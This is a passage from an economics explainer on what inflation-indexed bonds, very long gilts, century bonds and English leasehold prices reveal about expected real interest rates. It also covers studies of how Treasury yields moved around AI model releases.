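| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | August 2020 | 0.96 points | 0.6 points |
| D'Amico and colleagues | August 2020 | 1.47 points | 0.9 points |
| TIPS-only, basic version | November 2021 | 1.23 points | 0.6 points |
| TIPS-only, liquidity version | May 2021 | 1.00 points | 0.3 points |

Calculated from the same daily figures, the TIPS forward rate for five to ten years ahead rose by about 2.0 percentage points from January 2020 to September 2025. In the models, higher expected real rates therefore account for between 15% and 45% of the rise, and premiums and other distortions account for the rest. The highest estimate comes from the model of D'Amico and colleagues, the only one of the four that uses surveys. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that using surveys makes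 estimates of expected rates more variable.

The four models' agreement on direction is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be, because all four use TIPS prices and two are versions of the same model. If rates return to their averages too quickly in all four models, all four will understate the rise. But the Blue Chip measure has risen by about one point since 2020, and the long-run forecasts of Federal Reserve policymakers have risen too. Christensen and Rudebusch also cite Del Negro, Elbarmi and Pham (2026), who estimate a statistically significant rise of a little more than one point. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the expected real short rate has risen since 2020.

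The level is much less certain. Christensen and Rudebusch chart the four estimates without confidence bands, and the one-point spread can't replace them because it measures disagreement among the models, not the error in each model's estimates. Bauer and colleagues calculated 90% intervals for expected nominal rates at the same horizon, and these were wide both with and without their correction. They would have been wider if the calculation had allowed for uncertainty about the long-run average.

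### What happened after the forecasts

Economists can compare past yields with the short rates that followed. In January 2000, the ten-year TIPS yield reached about 4.4%. If that yield had reflected only expected short rates, investors would have expected the real short rate to average about 4.4% over the next ten years. From 2000 to 2009, three-month Treasury bills paid an average of about 2.7% a year and consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year, so the real short rate averaged only about 0.2%.

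The gap of 4.2 points combines two things:

yield − actual average = (yield − expected average) + (expected average − actual average)

The first bracket contains the premiums and other distortions, and the second is the forecast error. If investors expected an average of 2%, in line with the estimates of Crump and colleagues, premiums accounted for 2.4 points of the gap and the forecast error for 1.8. If premiums were zero, the forecast error was 4.2 points. Even for the liquidity premium at that time, the estimates described earlier range from close to zero to one point or more.

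The forecast error was probably large. The decade included two recessions and a financial crisis, after which the Federal Reserve cut its overnight rate almost to zero. Few investors can have expected all this in January 2000. But the size of the error depends on what they did expect, which is what the models are used to estimate.

Economists often look for premiums by testing whether the returns on long bonds are predictable, as Pflueger and Viceira found for indexed bonds. If investors' forecasts are right on average, predictable returns mean that the premium changes over time. But returns can also be predictable because investors keep making the same mistake. *Subjective Risk Premia* (2023) cites growing evidence of large and persistent errors in investors' expectations of short rates. Investors may overestimate how long changes in short rates will last. After a rise, they would then expect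 short rates to stay high for too long and would pay too little for long bonds. The bonds would later earn unusually high returns, which economists using a standard model would mistake for a premium.

A bias correction is meant to recover the true persistence of interest rates, but bond prices reflect the persistence that investors believe in. Suppose the true value is 0.90 but investors believe it is 0.98. After a one-point rise in the real short rate, a model using the true value would estimate that the expected rate 20 years ahead had risen by 0.12 points, when investors actually expected a rise of 0.67 points. For the AI debate, a model should use the persistence investors believe in, because the question is what they expect.

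Surveys, too, can measure expectations accurately even when the forecasts turn out wrong. According to Kim and Orphanides, market commentary in 2004 and 2005 seldom put the normal level of the Federal Reserve's overnight rate outside 3% to 5%. The rate averaged about 0.6% during the 2010s, so most of these views were more than two percentage points too high as predictions for that decade. They may still have been an accurate record of what people expected in 2005. But accurate forecasts six months ahead don't show that forecasters can predict rates ten years ahead, or that they share bond investors' beliefs about the distant future.

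A longer record would help to separate premiums from forecast errors, since errors should average out over time if investors learn from them. But TIPS date only from 1997, so their history contains fewer than three separate ten-year periods. Comparing yields with outcomes every day adds very little independent evidence, because the periods overlap almost entirely. Even those that began a year apart, in January 2000 and January 2001, share nine years.

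The next non-overlapping decade began in January 2010, when the ten-year TIPS yield was about 1.4%. Treasury bills then paid about 0.6% a year on average through 2019, and prices rose by about 1.8% a year, so the real short rate averaged −1.2%. The yield was again too high as a forecast, by 2.6 points. The gap averaged 3.4 points across the two decades, which seems too large to consist only of premiums. Investors probably overestimated future real rates both times, but two observations are too few to tell whether they usually do. No 30-year TIPS yield can be fully tested yet, because the first 30-year TIPS, sold in 1998, won't mature until 2028.

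## What can be learned from bonds longer than thirty years?

US Treasuries mature in at most thirty years, so at the end of 2026 they provide no evidence about real rates after 2056. The main indexed bonds that mature later are British. France's longest indexed bond matures in 2053 and Canada's in 2054, and Canada stopped selling indexed bonds in 2022. Brazil has one due in 2060, but its real yield is several percentage points above British yields, probably because investors want compensation for riskier public finances.

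### Britain's longest indexed bonds

British government bonds are called gilts. At the end of June 2026, the government had £692 billion of index-linked gilts outstanding, about a quarter of its marketable debt, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Quarterly Review* (2026). The longest mature in 2058, 2062, 2065, 2068 and 2073. Their payments follow the Retail Prices Index, which has usually risen faster than other measures of consumer prices. In 2030, statisticians will change how they calculate the index, removing most of this difference, so the difference matters little for rates after that.

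Several of these gilts pay interest of only 0.125% a year, so they are almost zero-coupon bonds. Hargreaves Lansdown's *UK Index Linked Gilts* lists prices from around the end of May 2026 of £50.42 for the gilt due in 2058 and £45.19 for the one due in 2068, before adjustment for past inflation. Without the interest payments, the two repayments of £100 were worth about £47.5 and £41.7. An investor could therefore arrange to turn £41.7 into £47.5 between 2058 and 2068, a forward rate of 1.3% a year.

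The table repeats this calculation for earlier periods. The last two columns add back the convexity effect, assuming that the real short rate follows a random walk with a typical yearly change of 0.5 or 0.7 percentage points.

| Gilt due | Real yield | Period of forward rate | Forward rate | With convexity added back, 0.5 points | With convexity added back, 0.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2036 | 1.9% | – | – | – | – |
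| March 2046 | 2.5% | 2036 to 2046 | 3.1% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| March 2058 | 2.3% | 2046 to 2058 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| March 2068 | 2.1% | 2058 to 2068 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 4.6% |

Forward rates fall steeply with maturity, but convexity could account for most of the decline. After correcting for convexity, the forward rate is the same for the last two periods if we assume the lower volatility, and rises by almost a percentage point if we assume the higher one. Nobody knows the volatility of real rates over the next forty years well enough to choose between these assumptions, so we can't tell from the gilts whether investors expect real rates to rise or fall after 2046.

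Longer bonds are also worse for detecting a small chance of very high rates. In the earlier example with a 20% chance that AI brings a real short rate of 12%, the average forecast is 3.6%, but the forward rate is 2.0% for year 30 and only 1.7% for year 40.

### Investors who need one maturity

According to preferred-habitat theory, investors who need bonds of a particular maturity, such as pension funds, influence the interest rate at that maturity. Economists proposed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and Vayanos and Vila (2021) turned it into a full term-structure model in *A Preferred-Habitat Model of the Term Structure of Interest Rates*.

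Their model has two kinds of investor. Preferred-habitat investors each buy bonds of a single maturity. The amount they hold of maturity *τ* is

−*α*(*τ*) log *P*(*τ*) − *β*(*τ*)

where *P*(*τ*) is the bond's price, *α*(*τ*) measures how much their demand falls when the price rises, and *β*(*τ*) falls when they need more bonds. If nobody else traded, the 40-year and 50-year rates could be completely unrelated. Arbitrageurs, such as hedge funds, prevent this by buying maturities that look cheap and selling those that look expensive. They maximise

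expected gain − (*a*/2) × variance of the gain

where *a* is their aversion to risk. It follows that the expected return on a bond, over and above the return on short loans, must equal *a* times the covariance between the bond's return and the return on everything the arbitrageurs own. Suppose pension funds want more long bonds than the government has sold. Arbitrageurs have to supply the rest by borrowing bonds and selling them, so they lose money when long bonds gain. The covariance is then negative, and so is the term premium.

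The model also gives a reason why long yields might respond weakly to beliefs about future rates. Vayanos and Vila chose its parameters to match the volatility of US yields and the pattern of bond trading. When the average short rate expected over the next ten years falls by one percentage point, the ten-year yield falls by only 0.35 to 0.5 points. The 30-year yield hardly moves after the same fall in the average expected over thirty years. Arbitrageurs who expect low rates would like to borrow short-term and buy 30-year bonds, but they could lose a lot if pension funds' demand for long bonds fell in the meantime. The results for real yields are very similar.

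For AI, this means that arbitrageurs could become convinced that real rates will be a percentage point higher for three decades without much effect on the 30-year yield. The result depends on pension funds responding only to the price of their chosen bond. If they too expected higher rates, they might postpone their purchases, and the yield would rise more. The model is therefore better evidence that long yields can underreact than of how much they underreact.

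### Pension funds and the yields of 2006

Britain is a good test case because a change in the law increased demand for long bonds. *Price Pressure in the Government Bond Market* (Greenwood and Vayanos, 2010) describes how the Pensions Act of 2004 let a new regulator intervene in pension funds whose liabilities exceeded their assets. The yields on long indexed gilts determined the value of those liabilities, so buying the same gilts was the best protection against a shortfall. In 2005 and 2006, pension funds bought about £11 billion of long and indexed gilts and used swaps to add the equivalent of up to £50 billion more. The government sold a net total of about £73 billion of such gilts between April 2005 and March 2007.

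Long real yields were above 2% as recently as 2003, according to Bond Vigilantes' *Long dated UK inflation-linked gilts*. In January 2006, the inflation-linked gilt due in 2055 yielded 0.48%, and the one due in 2035 yielded 0.72%, which was 0.49 percentage points less than one due in 2016. If we treat these as zero-coupon yields, the forward real rate was about 0.4% for 2016 to 2035 and 0.1% for 2035 to 2055.

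Greenwood and Vayanos find it hard to explain these yields by expected short rates, because investors would have had to expect a sharp drop, to below 0.5%, for the years after 2016. But convexity helps explain the level of yields. With a typical yearly change of half a point, convexity would lower the forward rate for 2035 to 2055 by about 2 points, so investors could have expected a real short rate of around 2%.

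The timing is better evidence for their view. Convexity can't explain why the 2035 yield fell below the 2016 yield during the pension reform, unless rates suddenly became much more volatile. Some of the general fall in yields was probably worldwide, since distant real forward rates also fell in the United States in 2004. Expected rates explain the growing gap between the two British yields least well.

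The government responded by selling more long bonds, including the first indexed gilt due in 2055. Long and indexed gilts made up 36% of its bond sales in the year to March 2004 and 68% in the year to March 2007. Even so, the gap between the 2016 and 2035 yields widened to 0.68 points in December 2006.

### From −2.4% to about 2%

Real yields later fell far below zero. Stapleton reports in *DMO sells 50-year linkers at record yield lows* that the government sold some of its 2065 gilt at −1.32%, then a record low, and that experts blamed the low yield on "structural" imbalances in the market. In 2021, the government sold the gilt due in 2073 at −2.4%.

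If that yield had reflected only expected rates, investors would have expected a real short rate of −2.4% on average for half a century. Convexity could account for about 1.1 points, again assuming a typical yearly change of half a point, but that would still leave an average expected rate of −1.3%. It seems much more likely that pension funds were accepting a negative premium of a point or more because the bond matched what they owed.

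At a yield of −2.4%, the 2073 gilt cost roughly £358 for each £100 of principal. At 2.1%, the yield on the 2068 gilt in May 2026, it would be worth about £41 before adjustment for inflation. Anyone who bought it in 2021 and held it until May 2026 would have lost nearly 90% of their money in real terms.

The yield rose by about 4.5 percentage points. In the four American models described earlier, the largest rise in the expected real short rate since its pandemic low was about 1.5 points, for rates five to ten years ahead. If British expectations rose by as much for every year until 2073, that would explain a third of the rise in the yield. The rest must have come mostly from the premium.

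### Forced selling in September 2022

Part of the rise happened in a few days. Many British pension funds had bought gilts with borrowed money, or made equivalent bets with swaps, to protect themselves against falling yields while still owning shares. The industry calls the work of managing such positions liability-driven investment.

This strategy is fragile when yields rise. Suppose a fund has £30 million of its own and borrows £70 million to buy £100 million of 30-year zero-coupon gilts. If the yield rises by one percentage point, the gilts lose about £25 million in value, which is most of the fund's own money. The lender asks for more collateral, and if the fund can't raise cash in time, it has to sell gilts. Its sales push yields up further and cause losses at other funds.

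In *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, Pinter used records of individual trades in gilts, swaps and repo (short-term borrowing against bonds) to trace the selling that followed the British government's announcement of large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022. Liability-driven investors, pension funds and insurers that had larger repo and swap positions before the crisis sold more gilts during it. Trading conditions worsened most for long conventional gilts and indexed gilts, and hedge funds profited by buying when others had to sell.

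On 28 September the Bank of England promised to buy long gilts, and the 30-year nominal yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The tax cuts may have changed what investors expected for the next few years, but it is hard to believe they revised their forecasts for the 2040s by so much in a week and then undid the change in an afternoon. Almost all of the spike in long yields must have come from a change in premiums.

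The same problem affects comparisons of gilts with inflation swaps. *Mispricing in inflation markets* studied British trades from 2018 to 2022 and found that pension funds and liability-driven investors dominate both markets. If these investors change their hedges, they can move both prices.

### Fewer natural buyers in 2025 and 2026

Demand from pension funds has since weakened. Most British schemes that promise a fixed pension no longer accept new members, so their remaining payments get closer each year and they have less need for very long bonds. The share of gilts held by insurers and pension funds, by market value, fell from 21.4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 20.2% in the first quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the Bank of England's holdings fell from £427 billion to £366 billion. Other investors, who may not need long bonds, have to own the rest.

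The government is adapting by borrowing for shorter periods. The average maturity of its debt fell from 13.7 years in September 2025 to 13.1 years in June 2026. It sold no indexed gilts maturing after 2049 between April and June 2026, and the UK Debt Management Office's plans for July to September included none. The 2049 gilt sold in April at a real yield of 2.16%. The evidence for later dates therefore comes only from trading in older bonds, many of which are held in pension portfolios.

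Long nominal yields have continued to rise. On 8 September 2026 the UK government sold £4.25 billion of a 30-year nominal gilt at a yield of 5.82%, the highest at any comparable sale since the Debt Management Office began work in 1998, according to trend.at's *Großbritannien zahlt Rekordzinsen für neue Schulden* (2026).

*Treasury supply shocks and the term structure of interest rates* (2023) used the model of Abrahams and colleagues to estimate how much of the effect of bond supply on yields works through risk premiums. After unexpected increases in British government debt, more than two-thirds of the rise in long yields came from higher real and inflation risk premiums, and expected inflation didn't change.

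The direction of this result fits preferred-habitat theory, but the two-thirds figure is too high if the model's factors return to their averages too quickly, as Kim and colleagues suspect they do in the American version. Still, the British evidence makes it risky to read the recent rise in very long real yields as a sign that investors expect AI to raise rates, since weaker pension demand would also push those yields up.

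### Bonds that last a century

A few borrowers have sold bonds that mature in 100 years. Austria sold nominal ones in 2017 and June 2020. The second pays 0.85% interest a year and raised only €2 billion.

A century bond with such a low interest rate is extremely convex. The 2120 bond began with a yield of about 0.88% and a price of about €98. A fall of half a percentage point in the yield would have raised the price to €139, but a rise of half a point would have lowered it only to €71. An investor who thought the two changes equally likely would expect an average price of €105, a gain of 7%.

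The correction for convexity is very uncertain at a maturity of 100 years. If real rates follow a random walk with a typical yearly change of half a percentage point, convexity lowers a 100-year zero-coupon yield by 4.2 points. That effect is too large to be credible, because real rates surely don't drift without limit for a century. The right correction depends on how persistent real rates are.

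In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold a £1 billion bond due in 2126. TMTPost's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成* (2026) reports that by 23 July its price had dropped to just under £90 per £100 of principal. A one-percentage-point rise in its yield would cost the holder nearly £15.

The Alphabet bond's price depends mostly on payments over the next thirty years. At a yield of 6% to 7%, only 13% to 17% of the price comes from payments after 2056. For Austria's 2120 bond, the share would be more than 40% at a yield of 3.5%.

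Alphabet might also fail to pay. Its bond's extra yield over a risk-free benchmark reached 1.4 percentage points in July, amid concern about how much technology companies were borrowing for AI. Colliander (2026), in *Alphabets 100-årsobligation har problem redan efter fem månader*, attributes the fall in price to the war in Iran and scepticism about AI. Such scepticism would raise the yield by making default seem more likely, but confidence in AI could also raise it by increasing expected real rates, so the same price could reflect either belief. Since the bond is nominal, its yield also depends on expected inflation over the next century.

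### Regulators' curves

Some published interest-rate curves extend to maturities longer than any bond's. European insurers have to value payments due in sixty years or more, so their regulator, EIOPA, publishes a nominal curve that extends that far. For the euro, EIOPA uses market rates for maturities up to 20 years. After that, the forward rate moves gradually towards a fixed number, called the ultimate forward rate, and gets very close to it by year 60.

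EIOPA sets the ultimate forward rate by adding the central bank's inflation target to an average of short-term real rates since 1961, rather than deriving it from long bonds. The rate for the euro was 4.2% when the current rules began in 2016, made up of 2% for inflation and 2.2% for the real rate. EIOPA later reduced it in steps, to 3.3% in 2024. If investors came to expect a real short rate of 10% in the 2060s, but euro rates up to 20 years didn't change, the official curve wouldn't change either, so it can't be used to measure investors' expectations for that decade.

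The official curve can affect market prices, because insurers and pension funds buy bonds to hedge against changes in the rates regulators tell them to use. In late 2011, Danish government bond yields dropped by 1.39 percentage points in five months. The regulator worried that pension funds were hoarding the bonds, and allowed them to discount distant liabilities at a higher rate. This lowered the measured value of what they owed and gave them less reason to buy the bonds.

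### What a 100-year lease is worth

Property prices provide evidence about a more distant future. Most flats in England and Wales sell as leaseholds, which give the buyer ownership for a fixed period, often 99, 125 or 999 years, while a freehold lasts forever. The price difference between a freehold and a 100-year lease on the same flat is therefore the value today of owning the flat from year 100 onwards.

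Suppose the yearly rent is *D*, rents grow at rate *g*, and buyers discount future rents at rate *r*. The freehold is worth *D*/(*r* − *g*). A lease with *T* years left is worth

[*D*/(*r* − *g*)] × (1 − e^(−(*r* − *g*)*T*))

so it should sell for a fraction e^(−(*r* − *g*)*T*) less than the freehold. If a 100-year lease is 12% cheaper, *r* − *g* is −ln(0.12)/100, or 2.1%. With real rent growth of 0.5% a year, the real discount rate is 2.6%.

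Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, applied this idea to almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013, and to about 380,000 private sales in Singapore from 1995 to 2013. They used regressions to compare properties sold at about the same time in the same small area, and controlled for characteristics such as size, age and, in Britain, the number of bedrooms. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for the middle of each range.

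| Years left on the lease | Discount from freehold price | Implied *r* − *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 80 to 99 | 16% | 2.0% |
| Britain, 100 to 124 | 10% | 2.1% |
| Britain, 125 to 149 | 8% | 1.8% |
| Britain, 150 to 300 | 3% | 1.6% |
| Britain, 700 or more | About zero | – |
| Singapore, 71 to 85 | 24% | 1.8% |
| Singapore, 96 to 100 | 12% | 2.2% |

These rates are far below the average real return on housing, which Giglio and colleagues put at 7% to 9% a year. Even if buyers discounted all rents at 6.5% and rents grew by 2% a year, a 100-year lease would be only 1% cheaper than a freehold. They conclude that buyers discount distant rents at much lower rates than rents in the next few decades.

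The discount rate for rents isn't a safe real rate, because rents are risky. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues found in *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* that property is exposed to the risk of falling consumption, so buyers should require a premium for that risk. The safe rate for a century ahead would then be below 2.6%. But as with very long bonds, the average short rate that buyers expect could be considerably higher than the safe rate.

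### Do leases differ in other ways?

Flats with short leases don't seem to be worse than other flats. Giglio and colleagues found no systematic difference in rent between leases of different lengths in about 29,000 London rental listings. Leases of 700 years or more sell for the same price as freeholds, so buyers don't seem to dislike leasehold contracts as such. Flats with short leases also take no longer to sell, and their buyers have similar observable characteristics.

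Older leases could still contain more restrictive terms. When Giglio and colleagues controlled for the original length of the lease, the discount for leases with 80 to 99 years left fell only from about 16% to 13%. But Silva and Szumilo (2026) repeated the study in *Rates of discount past*, using public records for the same places and years. They found the same basic link between lease length and price, but it disappeared when they controlled for the original lease length or compared flats in the same building. This is a serious problem for the British estimates, because it suggests that differences between buildings may explain the discounts.

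Comparing the same flat before and after its lease is extended avoids much of this difficulty. Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2024), in *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield*, studied more than 130,000 British extensions, typically of 90 years. They measured how much more a flat's price rose than the prices of similar flats whose leases weren't extended at that time. From this they estimated the expected long-run housing yield,

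*y** = *r** + *ζ** − *g**

where *r** is the safe real rate in the long run, *ζ** the risk premium on housing and *g** the growth rate of rents. They estimate that *y** fell from 5.3% in the early 2000s to 2.8% in 2023, and their 2025 version gives 2.7% for 2024.

The housing yield has not risen since 2021, although forward rates on 30-year real gilts rose by about 3.5 points between 2020 and 2023. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues infer that *r** has not risen either, and attribute the rise in gilt rates to shorter-term shocks such as tighter monetary policy. But monetary policy seems unlikely to raise a rate thirty years ahead by so much, and a higher premium after pension funds' forced selling seems a more likely explanation. Their inference about *r** assumes that the housing premium and expected rent growth didn't change in ways that hid a rise.

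This assumption is especially doubtful for AI. If rents grow as fast as consumption, we can substitute the formula *r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg* from the first section into the housing yield, which gives

*y** = *ρ* + *δ* + *ζ** + (*γ* − 1)*g**

When curvature *γ* is 1, as in Chow and colleagues' baseline, growth cancels out of the equation. Buyers could expect AI to raise growth from 2% to 30% a year without any change in *y**, because higher future rents would exactly offset the higher discount rate. A stable housing yield is therefore little evidence against expectations of rapid growth.

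Extinction risk would raise the housing yield only slightly. If a lease had 70 years left and buyers saw a 20% chance that humanity would die out before it expired, an extension would lose 20% of its value. The estimated yield would rise by −ln(0.8)/70, or 0.3 percentage points, and a small fall in the risk premium on housing could offset that.

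## Do expected real rates move when new AI models are released?

Nobody knows how big the premiums in bond yields are, but studying how a yield changes over a few days avoids part of this problem. Suppose the 20-year TIPS yield is 2.50% before some news and 2.45% three days later. If the premiums stayed the same, whatever their size, the average expected real short rate fell by 5 basis points.

Change in yield = change in average expected real short rate + change in premiums and other distortions

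If premiums move slowly, they change little over a few days. A premium that drifts by half a percentage point a year changes by about 0.6 basis points in three trading days. In 61 trading days it changes by about 12 basis points, which is as large as the effects economists have found around AI releases. Comparing releases with other dates removes a steady drift, because the drift affects both.

But the premiums don't cancel if the news itself changes them, however short the period. News about AI could well change them, as in the earlier example of investors who would become rich if AI arrived. Other news also reaches the market on the same days, so economists average over many events and rely on the effects of unrelated news to cancel out. The method also requires investors to learn about the event during the days studied, not weeks earlier.

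Event studies also detect only surprises. If investors were already confident that AI would transform the economy, and a new model was exactly as good as they expected, its release wouldn't move yields.

### Thirty releases from 2022 to 2025

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi study US bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Their 2025 paper covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. Some information leaks out before a release. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. The study therefore uses long windows, covering either 15 or 30 trading days before and after each release.

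On average, nominal Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release.

Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that treats each day's change in a yield as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases, plus noise. If a day comes five days after one release and twelve days before another, its change is the usual effect five days after a release, plus the usual effect twelve days before one, plus noise. Adding up the estimated effects for every day in the window gives the total effect of a typical release if all releases have the same effect and the effects of overlapping releases add up. In 2025 the average trading day fell within nearly four of the 61-day windows, so the results for that year depend heavily on these assumptions.

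Two tests measure how easily chance could produce such falls. The first repeats the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number in each calendar year the same as in the real list. The second keeps the real dates but shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This allows for one company's release prompting another's, but it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 because there is too little later data for them. The table gives the p-values for TIPS. A p-value of 0.05 means that a change at least as extreme as the one observed would occur about one time in twenty if releases had no effect.

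| TIPS maturity | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days each side | Shifted yields, 15 days each side | Shifted yields, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 10 years | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 15 years | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 20 years | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| All TIPS and nominal Treasuries, corrected | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |

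The last row corrects for testing a dozen maturities, a few of which will look significant by luck. It doesn't correct for using two window lengths. Andrews and Farboodi explain that doubling the smaller p-value is enough to do that, which gives 0.078 for random dates and 0.16 for shifted yields. So the pooled evidence from all 30 releases is suggestive but not strong.

### Faster and slower progress

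Some releases impress people and others disappoint them. To separate the two, Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. On one question, users forecast when a single AI system will first meet a list of demanding criteria for general intelligence. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

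Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. For these releases, the corrected p-values for the shorter and longer windows are 0.007 and 0.040 with random dates, and 0.030 and 0.120 with shifted yields. Around the 13 disappointing releases, no change in yields was statistically significant.

The size of the forecast change seems to matter too. In the shorter window, the ten-year TIPS yield tended to fall most when forecasters brought the date forward most (the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.61). In the longer window the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

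These results are fairly robust. Dropping any one release makes little difference. Dropping two or three releases can make the estimated falls in yields statistically insignificant, but yields still fall. The falls also remain after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and they appear in all three periods (up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025).

If investors reasoned like Chow and colleagues, faster progress towards transformative AI should have raised real yields. Instead, yields fell after good news and didn't rise after bad news. The lack of a rise is also strange, because investors with sensible expectations should be surprised in both directions about equally often, so the effects should roughly cancel over many releases.

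Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases may have contained good news. In another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 faster releases and 0.5 points around the 13 slower ones. But almost all of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was above 95% from late 2023 onwards. The forecast therefore can't explain much about the 16 releases of 2025.

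### Did the chance of a world without markets change?

A bond's payment would be worthless to its owner if humanity went extinct or if unlimited plenty meant that nobody needed money. If a release made these outcomes seem less likely, bond prices would rise and yields would fall. Andrews and Farboodi test for this by comparing a nominal Treasury with a TIPS that pays on the same date.

Suppose a 20-year zero-coupon TIPS costs 60 and a nominal zero-coupon bond costs 40. Investors then start to see a 10% chance that neither payment will be worth anything. The prices drop to 54 and 36, and both yields rise by about half a percentage point, but the nominal bond still costs two-thirds as much as the TIPS. The ratio changes only if investors change their minds about futures in which money still matters. For instance, if they expect inflation to be 0.1 points a year lower, the nominal bond gains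 about 2% and the ratio rises to 0.68. For bonds that mature in *h* years, the ratio is

nominal price / TIPS price = [(1 + nominal yield) / (1 + TIPS yield)]^(−*h*)

Across all 30 releases, the ratio rose at long maturities. The rise is marginally significant from nine years onwards, and more significant for longer bonds. Andrews and Farboodi therefore reject the idea that yields fell only because investors thought a future in which bond payments are worthless had become less likely. They suggest that investors may also have lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

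The test can't show that the chance of such a future stayed the same, since that chance could have fallen while expected inflation fell. The ratio would also rise if TIPS became harder to trade. The evidence is weaker for the 17 releases where real yields fell most. Around those, breakeven inflation fell only at long maturities, and the fall was marginally significant only at the very longest. Around the other 13, breakeven inflation fell at all maturities, though real yields hardly moved.

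### The opposite result for open models

Almost all the models in this sample are closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers. Other companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) studied 24 closed and 23 open models, including those from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, with windows of 15 trading days on each side of each release.

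| | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year nominal Treasury yield | Down 13 to 18 basis points | Up 11 to 15 | 27 to 30 |
| 30-year TIPS yield | Down 7 to 10 basis points | Up 7 to 9 | 15 to 18 |

For TIPS, the p-values are 0.03 to 0.16 for the fall and 0.08 to 0.19 for the rise. The difference between the two kinds of release is clearer, with p-values of 0.01 to 0.04. When all 47 releases are pooled, the effect on nominal Treasury yields is close to zero.

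This makes it much harder to say that progress in AI lowers interest rates. Open models are usually somewhat behind the best closed ones, but the technology is similar, and Metaculus forecasts shifted by similar amounts around both. Björkegren found no consistent difference between strong and weak models, or between open models from China and from elsewhere. It also didn't matter in this sample whether forecasters moved their dates closer or further away, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

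Björkegren suggests that open models may lead more firms to borrow and invest, or that investors may expect the benefits of open models to spread more widely. The difference between open and closed releases could also be a coincidence of when the models were released. The average trading day in this sample falls within about two release windows, so the regression often divides one movement in yields between an open release and a closed one.

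### Adding up three-day windows

Christensen and Rudebusch use much shorter windows and apply them to r* as well as to yields. Their method comes from Hillenbrand's *The Fed and the Secular Decline in Interest Rates* (2025). Hillenbrand adds up a yield's daily changes on the day before, the day of and the day after each event, and leaves out all other days. The total is how far the yield moved around those events.

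Hillenbrand found that three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings captured the entire long decline in Treasury yields. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, repeated the calculation in *A surprising pattern is hidden behind the trend in long-term interest rates* (2024). About 300 meetings took place between June 1989 and March 2024, so the windows cover only a tenth of all working days. The ten-year yield fell by a total of about 2.8 percentage points on meeting days, 2.5 on the days before and 2 on the days after.

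Christensen and Rudebusch add up the changes in the four r* estimates in the windows around 26 AI release dates up to September 2025. Their list of dates matches Andrews and Farboodi's for that period, except that they move one Google release from January 2025 to December 2024. The estimates rose by an average of 116 basis points from their lowest points in 2020 or 2021, but fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in the AI windows. The rise outside those windows therefore averaged about 144 basis points across the four estimates.

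Hillenbrand explains the Fed result by suggesting that investors learn about the long-run path of interest rates from the Fed's announcements. If they also wait for Fed meetings to decide what AI means for interest rates, the effect of AI news would show up then and not on release dates. But the r* estimates also fell around Fed meetings, by an average of 23 basis points measured from their low points. So if AI news has raised r*, it did so on days outside both sets of windows, perhaps through company results or the gradual spread of AI tools.

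### How much of the fall was in expected rates?

Christensen and Rudebusch report changes in both r* and the TIPS forward rate for five to ten years ahead, so we can estimate how much of the fall their models attribute to expected real short rates. We multiply the average daily change by 75, the number of trading days in the 26 windows, to get the total change.

| | Average daily change, basis points | Total over 75 days | Share of the fall in the forward rate | *t*-statistic |
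|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS forward rate, years 5 to 10 | −0.84 | −63 | – | −1.45 |
| r*, Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | −0.36 | −27 | 43% | −1.93 |
| r*, D'Amico and colleagues | −0.47 | −35 | 56% | −1.74 |
| r*, TIPS-only, basic version | −0.35 | −26 | 42% | −2.00 |
| r*, TIPS-only, liquidity version | −0.31 | −23 | 37% | −1.63 |

In the models, lower expected real short rates account for 37% to 56% of the fall, and lower premiums account for the rest. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the asset manager PIMCO, finds a similar split. It reports that the same forward rate fell by roughly 100 basis points across 43 release days since January 2023, and uses the model of D'Amico and colleagues to attribute about half of the fall in long-term yields to the term premium.

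These shares are very uncertain. A *t*-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and economists usually want it to be at least 2 in size. Only one of the five reaches that level. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the forward rate runs from a fall of about 150 basis points to a rise of about 20. Rates also probably return to their averages too quickly in these models, and if so, expected rates account for more of the fall than the table shows.

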